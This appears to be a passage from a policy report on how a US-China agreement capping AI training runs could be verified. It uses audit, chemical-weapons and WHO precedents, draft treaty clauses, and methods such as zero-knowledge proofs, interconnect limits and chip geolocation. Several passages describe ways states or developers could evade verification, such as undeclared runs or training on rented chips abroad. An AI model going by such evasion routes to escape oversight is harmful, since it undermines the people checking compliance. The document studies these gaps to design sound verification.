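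The United States and China signed an audit oversight agreement on 26 August 2022, shortly after five state-owned Chinese companies moved to leave American exchanges voluntarily, as Jones Day's *US and Chinese regulators sign agreement on access to audit materials* (2022) notes. The text is not public, and each government described it differently. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* gives the American version, and CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022) gives the Chinese version. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* compares them.

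| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of firms and audits | The PCAOB decides alone | The two sides coordinate the inspection plan in advance |
| Working papers | Complete, with no redaction for any reason | The PCAOB obtains them through the Chinese regulator |
| Personal and other restricted data | Inspectors view it in a closed setting and may keep what they need | Listed companies must protect it under Chinese data and secrecy law |
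| Interviews | Inspectors question witnesses directly | Chinese officials take part and assist |

The two accounts are compatible if Chinese officials pass on the papers unchanged and sit in the room without interfering. The first inspections tested this. More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks from September 2022, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). They chose KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, and examined eight of the firms' audits. They deliberately picked kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned enterprises.

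The PCAOB also tested the promise to hand over papers by setting two transfer dates, one midway through the fieldwork and one at the end. The Chinese authorities met both dates and handed over a substantial volume of documents. The board had sent the CSRC a list of witnesses four days before the agreement was signed, and the testimony finished on schedule in November. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction. The SEC's response, *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022), cautioned that access would have to continue in 2023 and beyond.

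Once they had access, inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC Hong Kong audits they reviewed, according to reports published in May 2023. That November the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. In a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, PCAOB board member Botic said that inspectors had reported critical findings at every firm they had inspected in China and Hong Kong.

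US officials have grown more suspicious since. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the SEC's chairman told a Senate committee in February that new PCAOB members would look into whether China was gaming the agreement. Botic's speech points to a possible gap, since about 70 mainland companies had listed in the United States by that point in 2025 and most of them used auditors outside China. An AI developer could likewise comply fully at a declared data centre while training on rented chips in a country that had not joined the agreement.

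The arrangement still works. In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, where he watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes the trip as the first mainland visit by the head of the American audit regulator.

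This is strong evidence that Beijing can open complete records to foreign inspectors when it chooses to. An AI verifier probably could not avoid the bans by taking a private legal form, since Chinese officials required the PCAOB to work through them even though it is legally a nonprofit corporation.

The precedent is much weaker for records that would incriminate the state. An auditor's poor work embarrasses the auditor, but a training log might show that a ministry had ordered a forbidden run. The United States also had unusual leverage, because Beijing wanted its companies to stay listed on American stock exchanges and Washington could remove them without any other country's agreement. It could threaten to cut off AI chips, but its export controls have already withheld many of the best ones.

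### Chemical inspectors and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, obliges each party to apply the treaty's prohibitions to everyone on its territory and back them with criminal penalties. Each party must also name a national authority to deal with the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Inspectors may examine any records they consider relevant. They may also question plant staff, but only with representatives of the state present, who can object to questions they consider irrelevant.

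Under a confidentiality annex, inspectors see the information only if they need it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. The director-general can waive the immunity of an official who leaks, so that national courts can try the case. But the organisation isn't liable under the annex for its staff's breaches, so a company that lost a valuable process could not claim compensation from it. An AI developer would probably ask for more protection, since one set of stolen model weights could be worth more than most chemical plants.

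National laws can also limit the access a treaty grants. The 1998 US act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention makes it unlawful to obstruct an inspection, the reverse of a blocking statute. But it also lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the United States. These limits have an effect close to that of a reservation, although the convention allows no reservations to its articles.

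China joined at the start and has hosted several hundred inspections. There is no public sign that the Data Security Law has interfered with them since 2021, although the law contains no exception for chemical inspectors. This suggests that a ban on giving data to foreign enforcement bodies does not cover a treaty organisation that China has joined, but the evidence is modest because officials may be granting approval each time.

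The treaty's hardest test would be a challenge inspection, which any party can demand at short notice at a site it suspects. No party is known to have demanded one. The treaty's good record comes from routine visits to declared plants, where the host expects inspectors to find nothing.

### The WHO mission to Wuhan

A World Health Organization (WHO) mission without a treaty granting it access fared worse. In January 2021 its team of international experts travelled to Wuhan to study the origins of Covid-19 with Chinese counterparts. The International Health Regulations gave the WHO no right to enter or see files, so it had to negotiate the terms with Beijing.

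The team asked for anonymised raw data on the 174 cases that China had identified from December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said the Chinese side supplied only a summary. He considered it standard to have raw data in an outbreak investigation, because the data show which patients answered which questions and how investigators drew their conclusions. In March the WHO's director-general also reported that the team had struggled to get raw data.

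Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese experts, replied that Chinese law did not allow people to take away or photograph some of the data, but that the two sides had viewed and analysed it together in Wuhan. Chinese officials later cited patients' privacy as well. Their explanation has some basis, since line-by-line medical records can identify people even without names. But it does not explain why officials could not have approved an anonymised copy, and the experts could not answer their question from a summary written by the party under examination. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said that China had still not provided much of what it had requested.

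The data law that now contains Article 36 was still a draft at the time of the mission, so repealing one statute would not have been enough. The mission also shows a weakness of reading evidence on site, because the visitors left without copies and each side could then give its own account of what they had seen.

### Six clauses and the objections to them

The audit agreement had a channel and a penalty for blocking it, the chemical convention has implementing laws and confidentiality rules, and the Wuhan mission had none of these. Comparing these three cases with the bans suggests six clauses for an AI agreement. The wording is illustrative.

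| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Approving authority | Each party names one office, whose approval satisfies every national law that restricts disclosure to the verification body. |
| Advance approval | By ratifying, a party approves the release of the records listed in the annex, whoever holds them. |
| Deadlines | The office answers any other request within ten days, and silence counts as approval. |
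| Implementing law | A party's obligations and benefits begin only when it has enacted a law lifting its bans for disclosures under the agreement. |
| Individuals | No party may punish a person, or let an employer punish that person, for giving the verification body accurate information about compliance. |
| Refusal | The verification body counts chip-hours that a party does not let it check as part of a possible forbidden run. |

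A single approving authority would spare an operator in Guizhou from working out which ministry to ask, but no suitable office exists. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no body in China or the United States has both the authority and an understanding of frontier models. In China, it lists the internet regulator, the industry ministry, state security, the police, the military and several others as having a stake. State security is unlikely to let another ministry overrule it. A government that wants to obstruct verification could also do so through a single office, so naming one helps only if its discretion is narrow.

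Approving some data for export in advance would narrow the problem. The annex could list the start and end dates of training runs, the number of chips, their serial numbers and the electricity used. An operator could then upload this data every week without applying for permission, and the parties could also agree that none of it is "important data". But states will list what they don't mind showing, and an investigation usually depends on other evidence, such as emails in which managers discussed what to declare.

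The list could also go out of date as AI analysis improves. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better analysis improves detection but also reveals more about everything else, so a power record that looks harmless now might in a few years expose how a rival trains its models. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial remedy. It has a quicker procedure for technical changes to its annexes, which take effect if no party objects within 90 days, but a single objection sends the change to a slower procedure.

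Deadlines matter because a Chinese security assessment for exporting important data can take 45 working days, or nine weeks, which is long enough for a 40-day training run to finish. Security services would resist any rule that treats silence as consent, because a secret could be released if an official overlooked a letter. A fair compromise would be to treat silence as consent for ordinary records and as refusal for sensitive ones. Either way, the verifier would have an answer it could act on by a known date, which the Wuhan team never had.

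An implementing law is needed most where treaties do not override statutes on their own. France has less need of one because a ratified treaty ranks above ordinary law there. In the United States, a president can conclude an executive agreement without Congress, but it would not ordinarily override the Stored Communications Act or the export-control statute. In China, an implementing law could restore the treaty exception for companies, which was in the first draft of the data law but not in the final text.

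States may promise such laws and then delay. Decades after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, dozens of its parties still lack laws that cover all its core requirements. Requiring states to pass the law before they can participate would remove the benefit of waiting, but the agreement would start later. The verification body would also need to check each law for exceptions that could undermine the treaty, such as the American president's power to refuse inspections.

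### Protecting people who report their own government

The clause on individuals faces the hardest objection, which is that no state will authorise leaks about itself. A government would see an engineer who reports an undeclared run in its data centre as giving away a national-security secret. The objection isn't limited to China. American officials would be very unlikely to accept a rule that let any employee of a leading laboratory pass files to a body with Chinese officials on its staff. An intelligence service could also send its own agents to the verifier posing as whistleblowers.

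Precedent supports the sceptics. Chinese officials take part in the PCAOB's interviews, and representatives of the inspected state sit in on interviews by chemical weapons inspectors. The clearest right to private interviews came from UN Security Council Resolution 1441 of 2002, which let weapons inspectors question Iraqis without official observers, inside or outside Iraq, and help them and their families travel abroad. The Council imposed this on Iraq's government under threat of war. Even then, many of the scientists approached by inspectors would not at first speak without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder present.

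A narrower clause has a better chance. It could protect answers given in interviews that the inspectors requested, limit the questions to the records in the annex, and treat any dismissal, prosecution or ban on leaving the country as a breach by the state. Inspectors could choose the interviewees at random and question dozens of people at each site, so that an employer could not easily tell who had disclosed information. An engineer in Guizhou who emailed an inventory unasked would still have no protection, even though someone like her is most likely to expose a run that the authorities wanted to hide.

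A government might still accept broader protection if it feared cheating by the other side more than disclosures by its own staff. Washington and Beijing would both have to feel that way at the same time, which seems unlikely in a first agreement. Negotiators who insisted on the full clause could lose the other five clauses.

### What follows from a refusal

The American audit law shows how to attach a consequence to a ban on giving evidence without disputing the ban itself. If the PCAOB found that a government's position had prevented a complete inspection, a trading ban would follow after a fixed number of years. The PCAOB did not have to prove that KPMG had done anything wrong or that Chinese law was invalid.

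An AI agreement could measure a refusal to hand over evidence in chip-hours. If an operator withheld the logs of 600 chips for 60 days, the verifier would add 864,000 chip-hours to the total that the state had to explain. Under a limit of 3 million chip-hours per run, one such refusal would not suggest a breach, but four would, because together they would exceed the limit. The state could clear the total by approving the release of the logs or by giving other proof that satisfied the inspectors.

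How much unexplained computing should trigger a response is a political choice. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. He proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

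Enforcement would be the weak point of an AI agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs, and they treat verification as essential because the parties do not trust one another. If either of those two refused access, only the other could penalize it seriously, and the other might prefer to resume its own large training runs. A small dispute over one site could then end the agreement. A graded response would be safer, starting with more inspections and moving to a suspension of chip sales after, say, six months.

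Trade penalties raise a further legal problem, because China's Decree 834 allows countermeasures against international organisations as well as states. The agreement would have to bar parties from using their blocking laws against a response it permits.

### Methods that move less data

All six clauses would be easier to accept if the verifier needed to take away less evidence. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, and that public authorities and industry would have to help identify arrangements both sides can accept. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures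 from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

Reading records on site is the most familiar form of oversight and needs no new equipment. It avoids the Chinese export rules but probably not Article 36. A practical version could follow the audit agreement, with inspectors choosing the files, viewing personal data in a closed room and keeping what they need to support a finding. A sealed copy left at the site and locked by both sides would help prevent disputes like the one that followed the Wuhan mission.

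A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Before a training run, an operator could publish a short digital fingerprint of its code and data, so that it could not later swap them undetected. Afterwards it would prove that the fingerprinted program had run, had used no more than the permitted amount of computation and had produced a model with a particular fingerprint. The verifier would check the proof without seeing the code, the data or the model.

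In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Proving an entire frontier training run this way is a much larger task. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. A proof about a declared run also doesn't cover undeclared chips, so inspectors would still have to count them.

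A proof is still data in law, because the operator would create it on a server in China and send it to the verifier. Read literally, Article 36 covers it like any other file if the verifier counts as a foreign enforcement body. A proof helps mainly with the export rules, because one that reveals only "below the limit" is very unlikely to be important data. France's Article 1 would probably not apply either, since the answer could hardly harm French interests. Article 1 bis could still apply, because a proof made to satisfy an investigator is created as evidence.

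A proof that showed a breach would be the most sensitive kind, however little data it contained. The fact that a state had exceeded an agreed limit could itself be secret, and Article 111 of the Chinese Criminal Law would then cover sending it abroad. These methods protect the underlying information, which is what companies mainly worry about, but they still reveal whether the state complied.

Checks built into the infrastructure change the legal question more, because some of them need not report anything. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections and a very slow external one, fast enough to send a chatbot's replies but too slow to exchange the updates that chips need when they train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cabling and seal it. The operator would then have no logs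 of large runs to hand over, because the hardware could not do them efficiently. The inspectors would still need permission to enter and to return to check the seals.

Other built-in checks do report results. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a server's signal quickly, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. In optical fibre it covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. A server that close to a data centre in Guizhou would also be in mainland China, and the measurement would be data stored there. A server in Hong Kong would keep the measurement outside the mainland, where Zhou and colleagues think Article 36 generally does not apply. But it would have to allow more time for the reply, and could only show that the chip was within perhaps 1,000 kilometres.

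Beijing is unlikely to accept either version on American terms. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China contained backdoors, citing calls in the United States for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied it. A location check designed and tested by both countries would address part of that concern, but it would still need an approval covering all automatic replies, because officials could not review each one.

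Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. That is plausible for trade secrets. Where a law bans handing over evidence without approval, sharing less data mostly makes the approving office's decision easier, but the office must still decide. An early agreement need not wait for these tools. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. They would rely largely on inspectors, documents and interviews, the methods that need the most permission.
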